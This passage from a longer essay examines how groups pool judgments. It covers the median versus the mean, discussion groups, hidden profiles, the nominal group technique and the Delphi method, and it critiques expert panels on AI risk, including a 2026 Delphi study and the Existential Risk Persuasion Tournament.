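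If a few first estimates are wildly off, an organizer can use the median instead of the mean, which is quicker than holding a discussion. Students in Lorenz's study estimated the population density of Switzerland, which was 184 people per square kilometre. Their mean guess was 2,644 and their median guess was 130. The median was still too low, but it was much closer because a few absurd answers have little effect on it. To be worth the extra time, discussion therefore has to produce a more accurate estimate than the median or a similar average.

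### Exchanging reasons

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) compared people's estimates before and after group discussion. At a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, a speaker asked 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first wrote down their answers alone. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, taking one minute to agree on an answer to each. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

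The researchers analysed the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first estimates. The researchers then calculated what the groups would have answered if they had used the median, dropped extreme answers, followed their most confident member, or applied any of four other simple rules. The average of the groups' real answers was more accurate than the average under any of the seven rules. On the questions the groups had skipped, which members answered a second time without discussion, the error of the average fell by less than 3%.

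What the groups did in that minute is less certain. The researchers repeated the procedure with 100 students and asked them afterwards how they had reached agreement. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" scored 7.7 out of 10, well above averaging their estimates. People may flatter themselves when they describe their own reasoning, but the failure of the simple rules also suggests that the groups reasoned together. For the Eiffel Tower, someone might suggest counting storeys, and the others can check both the count and the height of a storey, which they couldn't do if they had only been given a number.

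For organizations, an important limit is that the advantage appeared only with three or more groups. One group answer was no more accurate than the average of five independent estimates, and two were no more accurate than the average of ten. Discussion drew estimates closer together within each group but pushed the groups further apart, so averaging across groups cancelled errors that arose in each group's discussion. The average of revised estimates from five people in different groups was even more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium's first estimates.

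An organization with twenty staff could apply this by splitting them into four groups that discuss the question separately, instead of holding one long meeting. A committee of five is too small to split this way, and these results give it little reason to expect discussion to beat averaging on a question of general knowledge. However, its members may know different things about the matter they are judging, and in that case an average can fail badly.

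### Facts that only one person holds

Researchers call a decision a hidden profile when a group can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. Suppose three reviewers can fund one of two projects, North or South, and every strength counts equally.

| Reviewer | Strengths of North she knows | Strengths of South she knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | good budget, clear plan | skilled engineer |
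| Bea | good budget, clear plan | access to data |
| Cleo | good budget, clear plan | strong past results |
| All three together | 2 strengths | 3 strengths |

Three reviewers each see the same two strengths in North and a different one in South, so all three choose North in a blind vote. South is the better project, with three strengths to North's two. Averaging the scores also favors North, because each reviewer counts both of North's strengths but only one of South's. This happens even though the reviewers answered independently and had different evidence.

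Open discussion could solve the problem, but it probably won't. If each reviewer has a 40% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows, there is a 78% chance that at least one will mention North's good budget, because all three know about it. There is only a 40% chance that the skilled engineer, whom just one reviewer knows about, will come up, and a 6% chance that all three of South's strengths will. The reviewers will probably spend most of the meeting telling one another things they already know, and end it more confident in North.

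In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose among candidates for student body president. When every member had all the facts, most groups picked the best candidate. When each member knew only some of his strengths, most groups picked someone else, although together they had all the facts. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). They found that groups spend more time on facts everyone knows, and decide better when they bring out more of the facts that only one member knows.

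These experiments make discussion look worse than it usually is, since the researchers arranged the facts to mislead every member. In an ordinary decision, the facts only one person knows may well point the same way as the facts everyone knows, and then a blind vote gets the right answer without a meeting. But the members can't tell which kind of decision they are facing. A hidden profile produces unanimous first votes, so a committee that skips discussion whenever its members agree will skip it when it is needed most.

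### Facts first, then numbers

People have to listen to the facts as well as share them. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010), Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned at the start which option the other members preferred paid less attention to the facts those members then offered, and so were worse at finding the best option. If Ana opens with "I'm for North, and so is Bea", Cleo has little reason to listen closely to what Bea knows about South's data.

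Organizers should therefore collect blind estimates but keep them hidden until each member has had a chance to share what she knows that the others may not, including anything that counts against her own view. This way, nobody spends the discussion defending a public score, and the original estimates remain available for comparison.

The drawback of this order is that nobody can ask why one estimate is a thousand times larger than another until the numbers are shared. Discussion is especially good at catching such errors, as the experiments with pairs showed. The 2010 finding concerns choices between options, whereas Gürçay's students improved their numerical estimates even though their chat page displayed everyone's first answers from the start. I would therefore treat the order as important for choosing between candidates or grants and less important for estimating a quantity.

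Members also judge new facts by the preference they already have, so some groups choose wrongly even after every fact has been shared. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) therefore distinguishes how thoroughly a group discusses its information from how thoroughly and fairly its members think about it. This bias is a problem for blind first estimates, because writing down "North" gives Ana a preference before she has heard about South's data.

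The organizer can avoid this problem by pooling the facts before anyone estimates. Each reviewer sends the organizer whatever she knows that isn't in the file, without giving a verdict, and the organizer circulates the full list. Ana, Bea and Cleo would then each see three strengths against two and vote for South without having met. Their estimates would still have procedural independence. They would share more of their evidence, and so more of any errors in it, but that is a small drawback compared with missing most of the evidence.

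### Two ways to run the meeting

The nominal group technique, which Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, applies much of this order to a meeting. Members first write down ideas in silence. They then take turns reading out one idea each, and a facilitator lists the ideas where everyone can see them, with no debate until the list is complete. Next they discuss each item, mainly to clarify it. Finally, everyone ranks or scores the items privately, and the facilitator adds up the results. The technique is called "nominal" because members are a group in name only during the silent stages.

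When people take turns, a fact that only one person knows is as likely to reach the list as one everyone knows, and the private vote at the end lets people disagree with whoever talked most. The Decision Lab's *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies*, a consultancy's guide for leadership teams, recommends the technique for similar reasons. The technique suits open questions, such as which risks a new project faces, better than questions with numerical answers.

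Estimate-talk-estimate, the sequence that *Noise* recommends, is simpler and fits numerical questions. After the discussion, everyone writes a second estimate alone, and the organizer averages these without asking for a consensus. Navajas and his co-authors collected both group answers and revised individual estimates from the same people. The average of the revised estimates was more accurate overall than the average of the group answers, though this varied by question. Private second estimates also let a member who was outvoted in the discussion keep her view in the average.

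In 1973, Gustafson and colleagues found that estimates made after group discussion were more accurate than those of people working alone. But the people working alone answered only once, so the groups might have gained just from thinking about the question twice. The later experiments in Philadelphia and Buenos Aires make that explanation unlikely, because a second try without discussion barely improved accuracy in either city.

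One revision may be enough to get most of the benefit of seeing other people's estimates. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people guessed proportions in groups of six and saw one another's guesses between rounds. On a scale of 0 to 100, their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange and to 9.8 after the second.

### Teams in the Good Judgment Project

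All these experiments lasted minutes and used questions with known answers. The Good Judgment Project compared people working alone with people working in teams on real forecasts over months. It was one of five university-based groups in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. Volunteers estimated the probability of geopolitical events, such as a leader losing office by a given date, and updated their estimates as news came in.

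The project randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone and others to work in online teams, where they could share information and explain their reasoning. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Barbara Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that over the first two years, teams were more accurate than people working alone. Training in probability also improved accuracy, as did putting the top 2% of forecasters from the first year together in elite teams.

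These results are good evidence that discussion can help with real uncertainty, where people have to find scattered facts. They are weaker evidence about blind first estimates, because team members could discuss a question before making their first forecast. Teams may also have tried harder because others were watching. The tournament's questions resolved soon enough for forecasters to learn which teammates to trust, but a group estimating the risks of advanced AI may not learn this for decades.

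## The Delphi method: anonymous answers, feedback and revision

The Delphi method is a survey conducted in rounds. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The method is meant to let people exchange reasons without a meeting, so that nobody can sway the group just by talking most.

### A secret estimate at RAND

The RAND Corporation, a think tank founded to advise the US Air Force, developed the method around 1950. In its best-known early exercise, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by three quarters. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the experts were four economists, a systems analyst, an electronics engineer and a specialist in physical vulnerability.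 Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and their final answers from 167 to 360. FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* adds that the process took five rounds and that the median rose from 200 to 276.

The highest answer was now about twice the lowest, down from a hundred times. The estimates have never been tested, so nobody knows whether 276 was closer to the truth than 200. The report stayed secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer then described the experiment in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) and said they had devised the method to get the "most reliable opinion consensus" from a group of experts. That phrase combines reliability and consensus, and most of the later arguments about Delphi are about what happens when a panel reaches a consensus that isn't reliable.

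### The four parts

*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) defines a Delphi procedure by four features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the answers.

Panelists answer private questionnaires, so they can judge an idea without knowing how senior its author is, and can change their minds without losing face. Strictly speaking, most panels are confidential rather than anonymous, because the facilitator usually knows who wrote each answer but doesn't tell the other panelists. She needs to know so that she can remind each panelist of their earlier answer.

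In the classical version, the first questionnaire is open-ended. Panelists say which issues matter, and the facilitator turns their replies into precise questions, which the panelists then answer with numbers. She sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967; this is the same Olaf Helmer) describes a sequence of four questionnaires in which anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half must defend or reconsider it. The facilitator circulates the defences without names, and everyone answers again. She takes the mean or median of the last answers as the group's judgment. Most organizers now skip the open-ended round, and many ask only for numbers.

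Under the rule about defending outlying answers, a panelist at 60% has to write a paragraph to stay there but can move to 30% without writing anything, so a busy person may move just to avoid the work. The group will also never hear the reasons of two panelists who both answered 10%, even though those reasons may be quite different. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking everybody for reasons, partly because this worked well in an experiment of their own.

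Only the first-round answers are procedurally independent, and only if the questionnaire doesn't reveal what anyone else thinks. In later rounds, panelists have seen the summary before they answer. Anonymity hides who said 10%, so the director's position can't sway the panel, but a panelist can still anchor on the 10% or adopt it because she assumes the others know something she doesn't.

### Agreement without accuracy

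Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a research programme will produce a usable result within five years. After the first round, the facilitator tells them the median and invites them to revise.

| Panelist | First answer | Second answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 8% |
| C | 10% | 10% |
| D | 20% | 15% |
| E | 60% | 30% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 19.4% | 13.6% |
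| Gap between highest and lowest | 58 points | 25 points |

The range has more than halved, but the median hasn't moved. A funder who reads that the experts "converged on 10%" will probably trust the figure more than if she had seen the first answers, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. The narrower range can also mislead her, as it could in Lorenz's experiment, because it now excludes an answer of 40%.

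Medians generally behave this way. With an odd number of panelists, the median changes only if the middle person changes her answer or someone crosses from one side of it to the other. Being told the median gives nobody a reason to do either. Panelists could move towards 10% round after round until all five agreed, and the group's answer would be no better than at the start. Now suppose B reads an argument from D that she hadn't considered, and goes from 5% to 15% instead of 8%. The second answers are then 5, 10, 15, 15 and 30, and the median rises to 15%. That may be a mistake, but the exchange has added something new to the group's answer.

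The mean can change even if nobody's estimate moves from one side of it to the other. Here it falls by almost six percentage points, entirely because E went from 60% to 30%. This makes the mean more accurate if E was badly informed, but less accurate if E was the only one who had studied the subject.

Convergence of this kind is normal. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that in most of RAND's experiments a wide spread of first answers narrowed steadily over the rounds. The case for Delphi therefore depends on which panelists change their answers. One theory is that those who know most ("hold-outs") keep their answers while those who know less ("swingers") move towards the average, which shifts the average towards the better-informed answers. Rowe and Wright found some support for this in 1996, when panelists who were more accurate in the first round changed their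 answers less. Becker and his co-authors saw the same pattern in their networks in 2017 but could not reliably find it again in 2020.

Another theory is that the least confident people change their answers most. In that case, the average improves only if more confident people also know more. One 1975 experiment found that confident panelists changed their answers less, but Rowe and Wright found no sign of this in their own experiment.

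### Twelve studies to two

These experiments usually compare Delphi with a statistical group, which is the average of estimates from people who had no contact with each other. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted twelve studies in which Delphi did better than statistical groups, two in which it did worse and two ties. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two.

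The twelve-to-two result is less clear-cut than people often suggest when they quote it, according to the breakdown Rowe and Wright published two years later.

| Delphi compared with statistical groups or first-round averages | Studies |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy rose significantly over the rounds | 5 |
| Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that was not significant | 5 |
| Delphi did better under some conditions only | 2 |
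| No substantial difference | 2 |
| Delphi did worse | 2 |

The five papers may amount to only four separate studies, because two come from overlapping teams that may have analysed the same data. This count also gives a tiny study the same weight as a large one and ignores the size of the gain. Rowe and Wright admit that the differences "are not always high" and that the time and expense of a panel may outweigh them.

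The exceptions help show when the method works. In a 1971 study, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields, and less accurate on questions outside them. One of the ties came from an experiment by Janet Sniezek in which all the panelists had the same information. Rowe and Wright point out that such a panel had no basis for improving, since nobody could tell the others anything they didn't know. Avoiding this lack of source independence is a good reason to follow Rowe and Wright's advice to choose experts from different specialties.

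The comparison with ordinary meetings is more favourable to Delphi but rests on fewer studies. In an early RAND experiment, reported in Dalkey's *The Delphi Method* (1969), anonymous feedback more often improved a group's estimates, while face-to-face discussion more often made them worse. In a study by Klaus Brockhoff, however, Delphi groups did better than discussion groups on general-knowledge questions but worse on forecasts, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the method for forecasting. The discussion groups in these experiments were also mostly students who had just met. Rowe and Wright concede that real colleagues, who care about the result and know whose judgment to trust on which topics, might get more from a meeting than from a Delphi, though they call this conjecture.

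Delphi has no consistent advantage over other structured methods. In comparisons with the nominal group technique, two studies favoured nominal groups, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on estimation task* (2010) reports a later experiment in which all three structured methods improved on participants' own earlier estimates, but only Delphi was also more accurate than a simple average. Participants preferred talking in person and described the meetings and nominal groups as highly cooperative and effective, so an organizer who asks people afterwards which method worked best may well get the wrong answer.

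These results suggest that when the members of a Delphi panel have different knowledge, their final answer is usually somewhat more accurate than the average of their first answers. The gain is small and uneven, so a panel's final figure is not reliable just because it came from a Delphi.

### Reasons, confidence and the majority

Panelists can revise their answers because they read a good argument, were unsure to begin with, or saw that most of the others disagreed with them. All three bring the answers closer together. In *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*, Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) ask whether the process improves forecasts or only produces consensus.

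A fair test of feedback needs a comparison group that answers twice without receiving any. In two early experiments that included one, panelists who saw the group's average improved no more than people who saw nothing, and sometimes did worse. In Rowe and Wright's 1996 experiment, some people saw nothing between rounds, some saw means and medians, and some saw other people's reasons without any averages. Those who read reasons changed their forecasts least often, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer. The other two groups made larger changes that brought them no closer to it.

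Rowe and Wright take this to mean that social pressure moves people more strongly than information does, but that information moves them in a better direction. The results of their later study with McColl, in 2005, were less clear. Gürçay and colleagues report that in that study, feedback of either statistics or arguments was better than no feedback.

Hiding names doesn't seem to stop people from following the crowd. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants answered multiple-choice questions over several rounds and saw only a summary of the group's answers. They still influenced one another substantially, and whether this made them more accurate depended on how tricky the question was. The popular answer to a trick question is wrong, and a summary shows participants that it is popular.

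Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that panelists in a Delphi still face pressure towards consensus even though they never meet. They warn, for example, that a panelist's stated confidence may signal her status rather than her knowledge. Organizers sometimes circulate confidence ratings to help panelists weigh one another's answers, and this warning is a reason to use such ratings carefully.

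A recent experiment gives only limited support to the idea that better reasons are the remedy. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about near-future events. Participants gave an answer, a reason and a level of confidence for each question. They then saw between 6 and 18 answers with reasons, which the researchers had already collected from other people, and could revise their own. Two-thirds of the answers they saw always contradicted theirs. For each side, some participants saw one reason repeated in different versions, and others saw three different reasons.

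Seeing a greater variety of reasons did not by itself make people more likely to change their answers, nor did low initial confidence. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed their answers more often. The number of answers shown affected how often people changed their minds, but not how much their accuracy improved. Because everyone faced a two-to-one majority, the experiment can't show how strongly the majority influenced them, or how they would have responded to the same reasons without one.

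Rowe and Wright recommend sending panelists both the average and everyone's reasons. But the condition that did best in their own experiment left out the average, and they cite no test comparing reasons alone with reasons plus an average. An organizer could reasonably circulate the reasons first and the numbers a round later.

### Delphi without rounds, and Delphi with talk

Waiting for a whole panel to finish each round can take weeks. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, expected that experts would soon type their answers at consoles while a computer worked out the group's response and sent it back. Real-time Delphi does this on a website. Panelists log in when they like, see the current median and the reasons given so far, and revise their answers as often as they want until the survey closes.

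This saves time, but if the site shows the running median to everyone who logs in, panelists can see it before they answer, as they could in a shared spreadsheet, and the panel loses its only independent round. The organizer can preserve that round by hiding the group's answers from each panelist until she has saved her own, and by keeping her first answer on record when she revises it.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) brings back discussion. Each expert first investigates the question and gives a private estimate, usually a best guess with the lowest and highest plausible values. The facilitator then shows them the group's answers without names, and they discuss why the answers differ, in person or online. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and bring out evidence, and nobody has to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and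 the facilitator averages these second estimates.

This is essentially estimate-talk-estimate with a facilitator and a range around each number. The protocol suits a panel whose members may have read the question differently, because they can discover this in a minute of conversation, whereas in a written Delphi it may take a round. The drawback is that voices and manners reveal who is speaking, so the most fluent panelist regains some of her advantage.

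### Sackman's criticism

The harshest criticism of Delphi came from inside RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged the method by professional standards for tests and surveys and concluded that it was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He wanted to keep it only as an informal way to generate ideas and otherwise replace it with properly designed questionnaires.

In his 1975 book *Delphi Critique*, he argued that organizers chose their "experts" unsystematically, that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laymen's, and that organizers presented raw opinion as systematic prediction. He attributed what they called consensus to group suggestion. He also objected to anonymity, since unnamed panelists don't have to answer for careless forecasts.

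Helmer called this a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to the replies. Rowe and Wright later offered a more useful defence. They agree that many early studies were badly done, but argue that most laboratory tests didn't examine Delphi as its inventors meant it. The tests used students instead of experts and trivia instead of real problems, and they gave participants average answers as feedback instead of reasons.

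That is fair, but if the laboratory versions were too crude to discredit Delphi, they can't vindicate it either, and the twelve-to-two count comes from those same studies. Sackman's claim that nobody had validated the method is weaker now than it was in 1975. His complaint about consensus has held up better, because later experiments on feedback show that panelists move towards one another without becoming more accurate.

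### Consensus as a stopping rule

In his 1967 paper *Delphi*, Dalkey says that the organizers don't try to reach unanimity, and that a spread of final answers is normal and reduces the pressure to conform. Rowe and Wright likewise advise stopping when the answers become stable, which can happen while they are still far apart. They write that if panelists have good grounds for their different forecasts, it would be a mistake to run more rounds in the hope of forcing a consensus.

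Many organizers set a level of agreement in advance and run more rounds until the panel reaches it. Suppose 75% of panelists must endorse a statement, and in the first round 14 out of 20 do, which is 70%. The organizer runs another round, one tired panelist gives in and endorses the statement, and the report announces a consensus. That consensus is poor evidence that the statement is correct, because the procedure was bound to produce it eventually as long as the pressure to agree lasted.

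Philosophers disagree about what an expert should do when an equally qualified colleague reaches a different conclusion. Lalumera (2015), in *Overcoming Expert Disagreement In A Delphi Process*, lists holding to one's belief, suspending judgment and moving towards the colleague's view under certain conditions. Under a consensus rule, only the last of these is in effect acceptable. This does little harm when a group needs a shared convention, such as which outcomes a set of medical trials should all measure. It is much more harmful when the group is estimating a risk, because a funder or regulator may need to know that a quarter of the experts think the risk is ten times higher.

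More rounds don't reliably improve accuracy. In one experiment, estimates improved up to the fourth round and then stopped improving, while in Brockhoff's experiment they improved up to the third and then got worse. Rowe and Wright conclude that three rounds of structured questions are generally enough.

Panels can also lose members over extra rounds. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, warns that people may lose interest if a panel takes too long to reach consensus. If those who leave are mostly dissenters, agreement will rise even though nobody has changed their mind. When two of the six who rejected the statement drop out, the 14 who endorsed it become 78% of the panel, which is enough for the organizer to declare consensus. Numerical estimates can converge in the same way. If E, who answered 60%, leaves the panel of five after the first round and the others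 keep their answers, the gap between the highest and lowest answers shrinks from 58 points to 18 and the median falls from 10% to 7.5%.

It is uncertain whether dissenters actually leave more often. Rowe and Wright note that accuracy should improve if the worst panelists drop out, but they leave open whether those who drop out are the worst or just the busiest or most impatient. One might expect dissenters to leave first, because under the classical procedure they have extra writing to do and see in every round that they are outnumbered. Belton, MacDonald and colleagues, in *Improving the practical application of the Delphi method in group-based judgment*, treat dropout as something to plan for when designing a survey.

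An organizer already has everyone's first answers, so she can easily check whether dropouts skewed the results. She can compare the first answers of panelists who stayed with those of panelists who left, and calculate the change between rounds only for people who took part in both. If she also publishes all the first answers beside the final ones, readers can see how much the panelists agreed before they knew what the others thought.

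## Expert panels in rounds on AI risk

To judge what the rounds of a Delphi contributed, a reader has to compare the first answers with the last. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a three-round Delphi on 24 AI risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI-enabled weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), published the following June, gives the panel's final answers but doesn't report the first-round answers separately, which makes the comparison difficult.

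### Choosing the 272

To qualify, a person needed two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The researchers emailed people from a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals, and asked panelists to nominate colleagues. They invited 826 people in these two ways, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other panelists, about 109 people, came through professional networks the researchers approached and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. The response rate for this group is unknown because there is no record of how many people saw the invitation.

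Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Nominations from colleagues can also fill a panel with people who have learned from one another. The panelists lived in 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company.

Apart from one question about their top concerns, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. The 1971 experiment in which Delphi panelists improved only on questions from their own fields gives this design some support. But people often specialize in a risk because it worries them, and the design excludes outsiders who might have disagreed with them.

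### Between the rounds

The researchers collected first ratings in September 2025 and invited revisions in October and November. Before revising, panelists saw histograms of the group's ratings and the other experts' comments without names. A language model's summary appeared above the comments. On the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals, for example, the summary began "Concerned experts predict substantial to severe harm" and mentioned those who found the risk implausible only at the end. A busy panelist may have read only the summary, so anything missing or underemphasized in it could have affected many answers in the same way.

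The survey form also pre-filled each panelist's earlier answers. This saved people from rating everything again, but it made keeping an answer easier than changing it. An expert whose rating stayed the same for three rounds may have considered the other arguments and rejected them, or may have left the pre-filled answer in place without reconsidering it. Panelists may also have had only one chance to revise their severity ratings, because the supplement's sample of severity feedback comes from the third round, while its sample of vulnerability feedback covers the second and third.

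Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, which is a good rate for a long questionnaire. But the paper doesn't compare the first answers of the 58 who dropped out with those of the rest.

The study also doesn't measure how far answers moved. Saeri and colleagues write that repeated rounds help in "distinguishing stable consensus from premature convergence", but without the answers from each round, a reader can't tell whether experts already agreed in September or came to agree after seeing the histograms. She also can't compare the final estimates with the average of the blind ones, the usual test of whether a Delphi was worth running. The researchers have put their data online, so someone else may be able to do some of this analysis.

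### The estimates

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Experts did this once assuming that organizations and governments carried on as usual, and once assuming that they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

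| Risk | Experts who claimed knowledge of it | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, or an AI race | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

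Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10% even with pragmatic efforts. One of the five was environmental harm, which only 34 people rated.

These percentages are means, which can hide deep disagreement, and Saeri and colleagues say that experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe. They give a 95% interval for each estimate, such as 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks. They calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, which normally means resampling the panelists as if their errors were independent. The intervals therefore don't account for any error that the panelists share.

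The panel also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for reducing it, on scales from 1 to 5. The paper's main text defines consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it, though the supplement puts the second threshold at more than 50%. Panelists reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" and only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The definition of consensus may explain part of this difference. When the median is 5, more than half of the answers must be 5, which automatically meets the supplement's second condition, but a median of 3 doesn't guarantee this. The 90% condition has the opposite effect, because only two ratings lie within a point of 5, while three lie within a point of 3.

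When all the experts chose up to three top concerns from the full list, they agreed much less. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5%.

### Objections

The study has drawn little public debate. When Slattery (2026) announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. He suggested that if they would hardly change, AI might not have increased the risks, but only become associated with them because people are putting it into everything.

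One panelist had raised a similar problem during the study, asking in a comment on unequal performance across groups whether "harm" meant the total harm or the difference from a world without AI. Two experts could expect the same future and give very different answers depending on how they read the word. The rounds gave panelists a chance to notice this, which is one advantage of a Delphi study, but readers still can't tell from the published estimates which meaning the panelists chose.

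Calibration is another concern. Saeri and colleagues write that their estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that standard would treat 20% and 2% as agreeing. They also point out that forecasts for 2030 in earlier tournaments were far lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%. Those tournaments used a much higher threshold for catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, so neither set of forecasts can be used to check the other.

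Summaries of the results can also overstate what the panel agreed on. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, "Experts point to three implications", among them stronger controls and enforceable rules. The 272 experts answered questions about how bad the risks were and who should deal with them, but not about which measures would work. The three implications may be correct, but they are the research team's own argument and shouldn't be presented as the panel's judgment.

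### One round or three

A survey with a single round shows what experts think before they receive any feedback. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 how to define the points at which an AI system needs extra precautions. Of the 379 people invited, most of them from an OECD network, 166 took part. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements and could add reasons, but did not get a summary of the group's answers or a chance to revise their own.

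Participants generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but disagreed about what role the computing power used in training should play. They received no feedback, so it can't have produced their agreement. Saeri's readers can't rule out that feedback produced a consensus among his panelists.

But Schuett and colleagues couldn't tell whether respondents who disagreed had understood the question the same way. Some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean a level of ability together with the precautions it calls for, while others mean only the level of ability. The survey provided a definition, but Schuett and colleagues warn that people may still have interpreted the key terms differently. In a Delphi study, the comments after the first round might reveal such a misunderstanding.

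Even in a single round, the questionnaire itself can influence everyone's answers. The one used by Schuett and his co-authors asked in detail how thresholds should work but never whether they were a good idea, and they concede that it may have suggested thresholds were desirable. People can also drop out partway through a single round. In this survey, about 160 people responded to each statement in the first question, and about 113 to each statement in the last.

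Some organizers use rounds to map disagreement. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a two-round Policy Delphi, a version of the method for contested policy questions, with European policymakers, researchers and NGOs. They used the results to examine the main tensions experts see in the development of European AI governance.

### The persuasion tournament

The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute recorded how people's views on AI risk changed as they argued in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people who had been among the most accurate forecasters in earlier tournaments). Both groups estimated the chances of catastrophes from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other causes.

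The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, which the organizers later merged into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's summary of its arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts again. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organizers also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say and for persuasive explanations.

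In the tournament reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the median AI expert's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for an extinction risk of "roughly" 3%, but that figure comes from the AI experts alone.

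In a later account of the tournament, *Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Existential Risk* (2025), Karger and his co-authors write that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if both sides were simply trying to learn the truth. It is less puzzling if people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, on questions whose results they would not have to face for decades. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

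Forecasting alone first may also have made people more stubborn, since Deutsch and Gerard's students held on to answers they had written down. The tournament can't show whether it did, because everyone started that way.

By 2025, some of the short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that accurate forecasters weren't noticeably more or less worried about the long run. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so in July of that year. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would not have helped much, because both erred in the same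 direction.

### Eight weeks with the other side

The tournament covered many topics, so participants may not have spent enough time on AI to change their minds. To test this, the Institute held an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters.

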